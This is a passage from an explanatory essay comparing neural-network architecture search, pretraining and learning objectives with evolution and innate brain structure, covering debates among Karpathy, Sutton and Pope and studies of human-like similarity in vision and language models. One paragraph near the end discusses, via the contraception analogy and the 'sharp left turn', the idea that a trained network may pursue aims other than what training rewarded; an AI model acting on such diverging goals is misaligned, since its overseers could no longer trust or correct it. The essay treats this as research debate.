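| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |

Random search with shared weights nearly matched DARTS, though its 2.85% error rate was the best of six runs, which averaged 2.92%. On a language task, its first run did slightly better than DARTS and its second slightly worse. Part of the problem is that brief training doesn't reliably show how good a design is. Of four designs that DARTS found, the one that performed best after 100 passes through the data was the worst after 600.

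Picking the best of 700 random designs takes less than 10 bits of selection. If so little selection gets within a third of a percentage point of DARTS, most of the useful bias must already be in the search space. Selection made a much larger difference in the 2017 experiment, where the space was less restricted.

Some newer searches use language models to propose designs as code, so they don't need a fixed set of operations. In 2025 Yixiu Liu and colleagues reported that one such system, ASI-ARCH, had run 1,773 experiments and found 106 designs that improved on the best existing ones of their type. But language models learn from published research, so their proposals presumably reflect much of what human designers already believe.

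### Networks that work before training

Architecture search usually looks for designs that do well after training, but Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, searched for designs that do well without it. They tested each network with six weight values between −2 and 2, using the same value for all its connections in each test. The search favoured networks with high average scores and few connections, then varied them by adding units or connections, or by changing the function a unit computes.

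The table gives average rewards on three simulated tasks for the evolved networks and for standard designs. Higher is better.

| Task | Design | Separate random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole | Evolved | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| | Standard | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walk on two legs | Evolved | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
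| | Standard | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Drive a racing car | Evolved | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| | Standard | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

In the pole task, the evolved wiring pushes the cart back towards the centre of the track whenever it strays. The size of the weight affects how hard it pushes, but the behaviour works over a wide range of sizes. The racing network relied partly on learning, because a separately trained network compressed the screen's pixels into 16 numbers.

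The evolved networks failed when each connection had its own random weight, largely because the signs were no longer consistent. Gaier and Ha had tried to evolve networks that could tolerate separate random weights, and thought they had succeeded until they found a bug that gave every connection the same random value. Lachi and colleagues' networks could tolerate separate random draws because the networks' genome stored an average strength for each pair of cell types.

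On a simplified version of MNIST, the evolved network classified 82.0% of digits correctly on average when all its connections shared one random weight, and 91.9% when they shared the best single weight. Training each weight individually raised accuracy to 94.2%, while a small convolutional network reaches 99.3%.

Removing the individual weights doesn't by itself make a genome small, because the wiring also takes many bits to specify. The MNIST network has 1,849 connections among at least 266 units, and naming both ends of a connection takes about 16 bits, so a plain list of connections would take about 30,000 bits. A more efficient code could shorten the list. By comparison, Shuvaev and colleagues' genome of 1,353 numbers takes about 11,000 bits at 8 bits each and gives 91% accuracy before training.

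*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes another way to avoid training weights. Its algorithm starts with a standard network with fixed random weights, learns a score for each connection and keeps only the highest-scoring connections. These connections work only with the random weights they were selected for, so an animal that inherited only the choice of connections would need the same random connection strengths as its parent.

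### When to skip the outer loop

Outer loops can cost hundreds of times as much as the training inside them. Kumaresan (2026), in *Knowing in Advance When an Evolutionary Outer Loop Will Not Help*, proposes a test to run before building one:

R = s / G

s is the improvement from the best one-off calculation, such as ranking weights by how strongly the error depends on them. G is the best improvement from any low-compute method tried, including random choice and ordinary training. If R is at least 90%, the rule is to skip the outer loop.

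Kumaresan planned to use evolutionary search to choose which 1% to 5% of a language model's add-on weights to train for a new task. Training only the weights with the largest gradients improved the score by 0.32 to 0.34, about as much as the 0.30 from training all of them, and Kumaresan never built the evolutionary search. This test took 50 to 70 GPU-hours, while the first part of the search would have taken an estimated 400 or more.

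A weakness of the rule is that G covers only methods that need little compute. If a one-off calculation is the best of them, R is 1 by definition, even if an outer loop could do far better. Kumaresan built an evolutionary search in an earlier project, and random choices beat it by 0.906 to 0.805, but that comparison used only two runs. All the cases come from one lab, and an outer loop won only on an artificial problem set up to suit it.

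Kumaresan suggests that an outer loop is worthwhile only when it can improve something the inner loop can't. Innate skill in animals seems to meet this condition, because nothing a colt learns later can help it through its first hours.

### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

Architecture also affects a network's representations before any training. In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025), Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner measured how well the responses of networks with random weights to images predicted activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and humans. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, some convolutional networks came "strikingly close" to pretrained ones. These networks had many more filters in their later layers, while pooling reduced the number of positions each filter covered. Adding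 units helped other architectures much less, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

The networks were untrained, but the researchers still had to fit a statistical model to predict brain activity from the networks' responses. Their result shows that random convolutional features contain much of the information needed to predict the cortex's responses, but not that individual units respond as neurons do.

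*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares which images produce similar responses in a network and in the human brain. An untrained network matched scans of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than a network trained by gradient descent did, but its correlation was only 0.053 out of a possible 1. The study found no clear difference in a later area that responds to objects. The untrained network classified only 10% of images correctly, which is no better than guessing, compared with 75% for the trained one. A closer match to V1 is therefore a poor guide to how useful a network's representations are.

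Animal behaviour gives a similar hint. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* tested how well an untrained network could tell objects apart after they had moved, changed size or rotated, and found that the pattern of accuracy became more like that of rats in successive layers.

Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, searched for architectures whose random-weight networks matched the visual cortex. The best ones matched it better than pretrained classifiers did, though the search had selected them for that match. The designs selected to match later visual areas also became competitive classifiers once trained.

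### Replacing assumptions with data

Vision transformers make weaker assumptions about images than convolutional networks do. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced them in 2020 by adapting the transformer, an architecture designed for text. The network cuts an image into patches, typically 16 pixels square, and in every layer each patch can draw information from every other patch. All patches share the same weights, but nothing built into the network favours nearby patches. It learns a code for each patch's position, and after training, neighbouring patches have similar codes, so the network has learned from data some of the layout that a convolution assumes.

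Vision transformers need a lot of training data to match convolutional networks. Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, they were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. Trained on about 300 million images, they were more accurate. At one image a second, day and night, an animal would need nearly ten years to see that many.

Engineers can also supply the missing assumptions through training. Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook soon trained competitive vision transformers on ImageNet alone. They altered the photographs in many ways, such as by cropping them, without changing the labels. Cropping teaches a network that an object is the same wherever it appears in the image. They also trained the transformers to imitate another network's answers, which worked better when that network was convolutional.

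The assumptions built into convolutions don't seem to become a handicap even with very large datasets. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, and the networks matched vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computing.

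## Pretraining compared with evolution

Vision transformers use hundreds of millions of photographs to learn assumptions that are built into a convolution. Language models get most of their starting point in a similar way, through pretraining, a first stage of training on a large general dataset. The dataset is mostly internet text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Engineers then train the network further, often with rewards, for particular tasks such as answering questions or writing software.

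The pretrained weights are a prior for that later training. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared them to what an animal inherits, and in *Animals vs Ghosts* he called pretraining "our crappy evolution".

### Animals and ghosts

Karpathy's example is a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. If it started by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained network tries random actions in reinforcement learning, it would make little progress. Evolution has given it a better starting point through its DNA. Engineers can't re-run evolution, but they can pretrain a network to imitate a large amount of text, after which it can learn from rewards. At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent that was meant to learn to operate web pages by pressing keys and clicking. It wasn't pretrained, and it reached a reward too rarely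 to learn. Engineers now build such agents on top of pretrained language models.

He doesn't think the result is much like an animal. He calls language models "ghosts" because they imitate the documents people have left behind, and suggests they may be to animals what planes are to birds.

Karpathy was responding to *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the reinforcement learning pioneer that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September. In it, Sutton denied that pretraining supplies a prior. He argued that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and that a language model has no truth to check its guesses against because nothing makes one reply right and another wrong. He also said that animals never learn from examples of correct actions, and that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

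In his first argument, Sutton uses "prior" strictly, to mean a guess at the truth. Pretrained weights bias later training whether or not they fit that definition. When engineers reward correct answers to maths problems, a pretrained network gets some right and can improve, while a randomly initialised one makes no progress. Karpathy accepts Sutton's point about correct actions but not his squirrel example, because a squirrel's brain is far from blank at birth.

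In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, recorded later that month, Patel raised a different objection. Since the genome can't encode every synapse, evolution must have found an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining stores the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed about the genome but said pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds circuits that can work on new problems. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", because models rely too heavily on what they remember and do badly on anything unlike what is on the internet.

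The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy thinks the core would need about a billion weights. At 16 bits each, that is 16 billion bits, less than three times the capacity of the human genome. Mowshowitz expects the idea to fail because he thinks knowledge is hard to separate from thinking. He also rejects the claim that evolution supplies only an algorithm, arguing that it supplies a lot of knowledge, or the seeds of it, in very few bits. The deer mouse's burrow is some evidence for this view.

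### Counting the bits

The table compares pretraining with evolution and two other processes that people have likened to it. The pretraining column describes Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2024.

| | Evolution | Learning in one lifetime | Pretraining | Researchers' search for better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | DNA | Synapses | Weights | Code and training settings |
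| How much it can store | 6 × 10⁹ bits, about 5 × 10⁸ of them functional | About 10¹⁴ synapses | 1.1 × 10¹² bits | Perhaps a few megabytes |
| What counts as success | Surviving offspring | Rewards and accurate predictions | Predicting the next token | Test scores, cost and sales |
| Data | The lives of ancestors | One individual's experience | 15 trillion tokens | Results of earlier training runs |
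| What the next one receives | The DNA | Nothing, except through culture | An exact copy, if engineers want one | The code and the published findings |

Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the size of the training data as about 15 trillion tokens. Dividing the weights' capacity by the number of tokens gives

(70 × 10⁹ weights × 16 bits) / (15 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 0.075 bits per token

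This agrees with the 0.07 that Patel quoted to Karpathy. It is an upper limit, since a 16-bit weight may hold less than 16 bits of usable information. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues estimated that language models of this type can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight, which would lower the figure to 0.017 bits per token. Either way, the network can keep only a rough summary of its training text, which Karpathy calls a "hazy recollection".

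So pretraining also compresses, but its bottleneck is much wider than the genome's. Llama's weights have about 180 times the capacity of the human genome and about 2,000 times that of its functional part. Engineers can also choose the bottleneck's width. For example, Meta trained a version with 405 billion weights on roughly the same amount of text, which gives it about 0.4 bits of capacity per training token.

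Evolution also retains little information per generation. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that selection had added about 10⁸ bits to the genomes of higher organisms in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. At one generation per year, that is about 0.2 bits per generation. A generation is a much larger unit than a token, though, because it spans the lives of a whole population, while a token is only a few letters.

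In *The space of minds*, Karpathy argues that the biggest difference is in what each process optimises. An animal faces many different problems at once and may die if it fails at any of them, which favours general competence, but a language model is not discarded for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Companies also adjust their models to please users, which he thinks encourages flattery, whereas evolution produced drives for status, power and reproduction.

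### What a few bits could hold

If the genome can't hold the brain's knowledge, it might hold instructions about what to learn. Adam Marblestone, who used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, argued for this in an interview with Patel in December 2025. He thinks the brain owes its abilities more to its reward functions than to its architecture. The summary of the episode, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), describes these reward functions as complex and encoded by evolution. Language models, by comparison, are pretrained on one simple objective.

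The idea builds on Steven Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns and a part with inherited circuits. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* adds that evolution may have built separate objectives for different parts of the cortex, so that each part learns what the animal needs in its habitat. Specifying an objective, such as an inborn taste for sugar, can take much less information than specifying everything the animal learns from it.

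Cell types offer some indirect evidence. In 2023 Zizhen Yao, Hongkui Zeng and colleagues sorted the cells of the mouse brain into about 5,300 groups by gene activity. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had many more kinds of neuron than the cortex. This is what one would expect if the genome devoted more of its instructions to inherited drives than to the cortex, though the number of cell types is only a rough measure of those instructions.

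### Learning with fixed weights

A pretrained model can also learn without changing its weights. If a prompt lists three invented words with their plurals, the model can often form the plural of a fourth in the same way. This in-context learning lasts only as long as the prompt. Pretraining is then the outer loop, and adapting to one prompt is the inner loop. Lange and Sprekeler's networks also learned through their internal activity, but the researchers had deliberately trained them on many small tasks. A language model gets this practice by accident, because the internet contains many lists, tables and translations in which the end follows a pattern set at the beginning, and predicting the end well requires picking up the pattern.

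Patel described this inner process as something other than gradient descent. Karpathy wasn't so sure, and the simplest case shows why. Suppose the prompt gives pairs of numbers x and y that obey y = wx, followed by a new x. A learner that starts at w = 0 and takes one step of gradient descent, with step size η, arrives at w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ. Its prediction for the new x is therefore

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ × x)

A transformer can calculate this directly. Its attention layers add up values from earlier tokens (here the yᵢ), each weighted by how well that token matches the current one (here xᵢ × x). With the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), a step size of 1/5 and a new x of 3, the sum is (9 + 36)/5 = 9, which is correct. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues trained small, simplified transformers on problems like this and found that they learned to do nearly the same calculation. Full-sized language models may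 do something different.

That year, Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind tested what makes the inner loop appear. They showed a transformer eight labeled images of handwritten characters and asked it to label a ninth. In some training sequences, the ninth character appeared several times among the eight, so the network could find the answer in the prompt. In the others, it had to remember the label from earlier training. They then kept the weights fixed and tested the network on characters it had never seen, using two arbitrary labels.

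Networks trained without any of the repeating sequences did no better than guessing. Networks trained mostly on repeating sequences learned the new characters from the prompt, and a larger variety of training characters helped. Recurrent networks of similar size never learned to do this, so the architecture mattered as well as the data. Networks that relied more on the prompt usually remembered fewer labels in their weights. Networks could do both when a few characters in the data were common and most were rare, as with words in natural language. Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that the ability to learn from the prompt often faded with much longer training, as the networks came to rely on their weights instead.

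These results fit what Lange and Sprekeler found about lifetimes. An outer loop produces an inner learner when the answer varies too much to store, and may stop producing one when it can store the answer.

Patel suggested that models seem cleverest in context partly because they store much more per token of a prompt than per token of pretraining data. Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each prompt token, some 35 million times the 0.07 bits per token that pretraining leaves in the weights. Measured as information rather than storage, though, the ratio is at most a few hundred. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so identifying one takes at most 17 bits, and the network could recalculate the intermediate results from the prompt and the weights. The prompt is still much easier for the network to use than something it read once in training.

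### Genes as weights, or as something else

Karpathy compares evolution to pretraining, and so genes to weights. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* attributes a similar comparison to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. In his version, natural selection adjusts genes to increase fitness, just as gradient descent adjusts weights to reduce error.

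Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that AI training is closer to learning within a lifetime than to evolution. He disputes the prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly exceed what the methods that had kept it safe can handle, as human abilities went beyond anything evolution had prepared for.

Pope calculates that a brain making two updates a second for 20 years would make about 1.2 billion in the time that evolution makes one. Most animals lose everything they have learned when they die, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. On this account, humans advanced rapidly because culture began to preserve learning that had previously been almost entirely lost.

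AI engineers instead put most of their computing power into one large run and keep the weights. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some of its performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope concludes that AI can't make a billionfold gain by starting to keep learning that was previously wasted. He accepts that progress could still speed up quickly if AI did AI research or gathered its own training data, but thinks people should judge those possibilities on evidence about AI.

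His numbers are guesses, though the argument would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of a thousand. He is less convincing when he completely sets aside inner learners that disappear. In-context learning is one, since its results vanish with the prompt, but it is comparatively small. Llama 3's main training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, which gives an inner learner thousands of steps, not a billion. But Karpathy mentions that agents now keep notes in files that they can read later, which begins to resemble culture. Researchers can measure how much such notes add, and how fast.

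Others compare evolution to AI researchers. On this view, the genome corresponds to the code, which specifies an architecture, a learning rule and a reward, and the adult brain corresponds to the trained weights. The sizes are at least plausible. If 1% of the genome concerned the design of the brain, that would be about 8 megabytes, an ordinary size for a software project. Researchers also work somewhat like natural selection, trying variants and copying what succeeds. But unlike mutation, they have reasons for what they try, and they can borrow ideas from competitors' papers.

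### The genome anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an influential forecast that depended on the choice between these pairings. She estimated when AI might transform the economy based on how much computation training it would take. One of her six estimates, the genome anchor, assumed a network with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes, roughly 750 million. Training it would take about 10³³ arithmetic operations in her central estimate, a large number because she assumed that feedback would be rare, as it is in evolution. She gave the anchor 10% of the weight in her forecast.

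Llama 3 70B has over 90 times as many weights as the human genome has bytes, and it has not transformed the economy. This doesn't refute the genome anchor, which assumes that a network with one weight per byte would be enough only after far more training than Llama received. The problem is that the anchor treats a byte of DNA as a weight. The genome builds a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, and those synapses then learn. If genes correspond to code, we can't infer the number of weights from the size of the genome.

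In 2022, Cotra moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040. She had come to picture AI that automates AI research, where data is plentiful, feedback is quick, and a system might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. That made the long, evolution-like training tasks less important to her forecast.

### Which conclusions depend on the pairing

How wasteful language models look depends on whether pretraining is compared with childhood alone or with evolution as well. A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, so Llama 3 was trained on tens of thousands of times as much language. That makes it a very inefficient learner if pretraining corresponds to childhood. But if pretraining corresponds to evolution too, comparing word counts leaves out the evolution of the child's ancestors.

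Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, doesn't think evolution explains the whole gap. He told Patel (2025), in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He grants that evolution may have prepared people to see, hear and move. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people still learn them from relatively few examples, so he suspects that human learning is simply better. However, a new skill can use brain areas that evolved earlier. Stanislas Dehaene and others have found that reading recruits much the same patch of visual cortex in people who use very different scripts, although writing is only about 5,000 years old. Inherited biases could help with algebra in a similar way.

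Whether AI has a genomic bottleneck also depends on which part of it is compared to the genome. If the weights correspond to genes, there is hardly a bottleneck, since engineers can copy the weights in full. If the code corresponds to genes, a few megabytes of it, together with the training data, produce a trillion bits of weights, which is much closer to how a short genome builds a brain. But nobody selects code for being short, so any pressure towards general rules would have to come from somewhere else.

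The choice of analogy also affects arguments about an AI's aims. People use contraception, although selection favoured leaving more children. If genes correspond to weights, this suggests that a trained network may also pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Pope replies that a person born today is a new training run on new data, not an old system in new surroundings, and that the brain's rewards never included the number of descendants. He thinks it far more informative to ask how people's values develop from the rewards they experience, though mainly because he considers evolution such a poor guide.

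If we think of genes as code, an engineer writing a reward function is in the same position as evolution. The reward has to guide a learner through situations nobody foresaw. For example, a taste for sugar once led people to ripe fruit but now leads them to fizzy drinks. Unlike evolution, the engineer can watch the training and change the reward partway through.

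## What decides which things a network treats as similar

A taste for sugar helps an animal find fruit only if the animal treats the next piece of fruit as similar to the last one. Quine thought animals were born with a standard for judging similarity. An artificial network's standard could come from its architecture, its training data or its objective, the quantity that training is designed to improve. Researchers have tried to find out how much each contributes, ideally by changing one and keeping the others fixed.

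### Measuring similarity

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. To get a network's answer, researchers compare its representations of the pictures, often by cosine similarity:

similarity of x and y = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two representations, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in x. The two most similar pictures form a pair, and the third is the odd one out.

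Suppose network A represents each picture by two numbers, the first high for animals and the second high for green things. A lizard is (3, 4), a leaf (0, 5) and a horse (5, 0). The similarity of the lizard and the leaf is (3 × 0 + 4 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 0.8. Network B is the same but halves the second number.

| Network | Lizard and leaf | Lizard and horse | Leaf and horse | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
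| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | Horse |
| B | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0 | Leaf |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares which pictures two systems treat as similar. Researchers list the similarity of every pair of pictures in each system and correlate the two lists, usually by rank. Suppose a person finds the lizard and horse most alike, then the lizard and leaf, then the leaf and horse. Network B ranks the pairs the same way, so its correlation with the person is 1. Network A swaps the first two pairs, so its correlation is 0.5. RSA also works with brain scans, because it doesn't require matching each unit in a network to a spot in the brain.

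Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, compares two networks' responses to the same pictures:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables with a row for each picture and a column for each unit, with each column's average subtracted. The bars again mean the square root of the sum of squares. A score of 1 means that the two arrangements of pictures differ only by rotation and overall scale.

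Networks A and B have a CKA of 0.98 but differ on the odd one out, because in both the lizard lies between the leaf and the horse, and a small shift changes which of them is closer. CKA also gives the most weight to whatever varies most in the networks' activity. *Representation Biases* warns that networks represent some features, such as simpler ones, much more strongly than others, and that this can distort comparisons with brains.

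### Predicting which picture people leave out

In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested a wide range of vision networks on 1.46 million odd-one-out choices that 5,301 people made about pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Guessing would match a third of the choices, and people disagree with one another often enough that no model could match more than about 67%.

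Networks that classified photographs better were hardly any better at predicting people's choices, with a correlation of only 0.1 between the two scores. Networks with different architectures but the same objective predicted those choices about equally well, while networks with the same architecture but different objectives differed substantially. The number of weights made no consistent difference. Among networks trained without labels, those that learned to tell different pictures apart did better than those that only learned to match altered copies of the same picture.

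The training data mattered too. Networks trained on captioned pictures, or on much larger collections of labelled ones, produced better matches than networks trained on ImageNet. But training on EcoSet, a set of photographs designed to give networks more human-like vision, produced worse matches than training on ImageNet.

The team then fitted a linear transformation to each network's representations, which can stretch or shrink features, as network B shrinks greenness. This raised agreement with people, both on pictures not used in the fitting and on two other sets of human judgements. The best networks reached 60% to 61.5% agreement whether they trained on 400 million pictures or 6.6 billion, so more data alone seems unlikely to close the gap. They did well on animals and food but worse on royal or sports-related objects, perhaps because objects like a crown and a throne are linked more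 by their social role than by how they look.

### Texture and shape

An earlier experiment showed how much training pictures can change what a network treats as similar. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified this picture as an Indian elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture of such pictures, people chose the shape 96% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22% of the time.

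The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. The same architecture, trained on these pictures, classified by shape 81% of the time. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to rely on shape, but training did little to encourage this when texture was enough to get the right answer.

Reliance on texture is no longer true of vision networks in general. More varied training pictures and larger datasets both reduce it. In 2023 Google researchers reported that a vision transformer with 22 billion weights chose shape over texture 87% of the time, though it differed from ResNet-50 in size, architecture and training data, so the result can't be attributed to any one of these. In 2024 Paul Gavrikov and colleagues found that they could move a model that handles both pictures and text from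 49% to 72% shape choices just by changing the prompt, so its standard for similarity depends partly on what it is asked. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) tries to encourage reliance on shape by changing how a network pools its responses.

### Comparisons with the brain

Studies of brain activity rank the three factors differently. Conwell and colleagues (2021), in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, used 72 networks to predict how 16 visual areas of the human brain respond to pictures. Large differences in architecture, such as whether a network had convolutions, mattered very little, while the training task had clear effects.

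In 2024 Colin Conwell, Talia Konkle and colleagues compared 224 models, trying to vary one factor at a time. Convolutional networks predicted brain responses about as well as transformers, and networks trained on pictures alone did about as well as those trained on pictures with captions. The training images had the largest and most consistent effect. An earlier comparison, *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, had kept the architecture the same and found that training on varied objects or places predicted brain responses better than training on faces alone.

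The training objective mattered a good deal for the odd-one-out choices but little for predicting brain activity. This is probably partly because researchers usually predict brain activity by fitting a weight to each of the network's features, which could make one network's representation match another's. Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly found that their linear transformation reduced the differences between networks with different objectives. Conwell's team found that networks with clearly different representations predicted brain activity about equally well, and suspected that the standard methods were too flexible.

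Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, suggest another reason. They reduced each network to fewer than ten dimensions that it shared with other networks, and its similarity to the brain changed little. A score that depends mostly on what networks have in common is a poor measure of how they differ.

The match between networks and the brain looks weaker when it is measured without fitted weights. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021, *Limits to visual representational correspondence*) used RSA to compare 14 convolutional networks with human brain scans. None fully captured how higher visual areas represent real objects, whatever its architecture or training.

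Most comparisons between brains and networks use networks that other people trained, which differ in many ways at once. For *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) instead trained versions of one vision transformer, DINOv3, which learns without labels. Training raised the average correlation between predicted and actual brain responses from 0.03 to 0.09. Increasing the number of weights from 21 million to 1.1 billion raised it only from 0.096 to 0.107.

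They also trained the same architecture separately on 10 million ordinary photographs, 10 million satellite images and 10 million microscope images of cells. All three improved the match to the brain, but ordinary photographs improved it most. Some of what a visual system learns therefore doesn't depend on seeing the scenes that people see. All these networks had the same objective, so the experiment can't show how much the objective matters.

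### Eight categories instead of a thousand

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, varied only the labels. They trained networks from scratch on the same ImageNet photographs, divided into between 2 and 64 broad classes instead of the usual 1,000. To make two classes, they found the direction in which an existing network's representations of the photographs varied most and split the photographs at the middle. Splitting along the next two directions as well gave eight classes.

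Measured by RSA, networks trained on as few as eight classes matched higher visual areas in people and macaques at least as well as networks trained on 1,000. They matched human similarity judgements better overall, and for 82% of objects. On those judgements, they also beat every pretrained model tested, including DINOv3 and CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. The result held for four architectures. Networks trained on broad classes with only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of ImageNet, still did better than a network trained on all of ImageNet with 1,000 classes.

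The choice of classes mattered. When Mehta and Bonner split the photographs by raw pixel values, which mostly reflect properties like brightness and contrast, the trained networks matched the higher visual areas worse than an untrained one did. When they instead classified objects as natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, the network matched human similarity judgements better than one trained on 1,000 classes, and matched the brain equally well.

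These results don't show that human-like similarity can arise without human help. The most successful classes came from CLIP, which learned from captions that people wrote, and the researchers chose the three hand-made distinctions because these were known to organise the visual cortex. A network trained on such classes is likely to pick up some of the human standard of similarity from them.

### Training towards human judgements

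Engineers can also train networks directly to match human similarity judgments. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) first fitted a linear transformation to a large network so that it predicted which of three images people would pick as the odd one out. They used the transformed network to label triplets of ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned other networks to reproduce those labels. They added a penalty for moving the weights far from their pretrained values, similar to the implicit penalty that Grant and colleagues found in MAML.

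To test the result, the team collected new choices from 473 people. The table shows how often the networks chose the same picture as the majority. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Triplet | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Things on either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

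The networks were weakest at comparing things as different as a dog and a fish, where the worst of them did little better than guessing. One network had placed lizards near plants and fruit because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. The new training moved them towards other animals. The networks could score higher than people because a majority's choice is easier to predict than one person's.

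This experiment also tested whether changing which things a network treats as similar affects how it learns and generalises, which odd-one-out scores alone can't show. The new training improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons when the networks had to learn categories from one labelled picture per category. It also helped when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures.

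### Language models

Researchers can give a language model the odd-one-out task in words or calculate its answers from its internal activity. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 choices from each of 77 models. Models further trained to follow instructions tended to agree more with people, while the number of weights and pretraining on pictures as well as text made little difference. But the models differed in many ways at once, so statistics can't separate these factors as cleanly as training models specifically to compare them would.

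Language models may also group things differently from people. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) reports that people sometimes pair *cat* with *meow*, by association, while models pair it with *rat*, by type, but it bases this on only a few examples.

The similarities measured in a model also depend on how it is questioned. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), similarities based on a model's lists of objects' features accounted for 89% of the variation in people's ratings of pairs, while those based on its odd-one-out choices accounted for 69%. People's answers were more consistent across methods. The models in that study are now old, but Gavrikov's result with prompts also suggests that the method matters.

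Models that combine vision and language still share some of the weaknesses of vision networks. Two versions of Google's Gemini, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, did about as well on Muttenthaler's new triplets as the better pretrained vision networks, but much worse than the networks trained to match human judgements.

Language can still be a useful training target for vision. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, trained networks to turn a picture into a language model's representation of its caption. These networks matched the brain better than many leading vision models, despite being trained on far fewer pictures.

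### The closest match to an evolved standard

An evolved standard of similarity must exist before an animal learns anything and come from a small genome. Architecture meets both conditions, but in these experiments it had little effect on which objects a network treated as similar. Pretraining has a large effect, but it relies on millions of pictures that no newborn has seen. Training on people's choices copies a standard that evolution and childhood have already produced.

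Prototypical networks learn what counts as similar in a way closer to evolution, because their outer loop keeps whatever similarities help with learning new classes. But they pass on all their weights, without a bottleneck. A coarse objective looks easier to inherit, since labelling a picture as one of eight classes takes only three bits. Mehta and Bonner suggest that the brain could supply coarse labels through the thalamus or amygdala, and cite evidence that the visual cortex distinguishes several categories by two months of age. On this view, genes would supply crude categories and experience would fill in the rest, much as Byrnes proposes for goslings.

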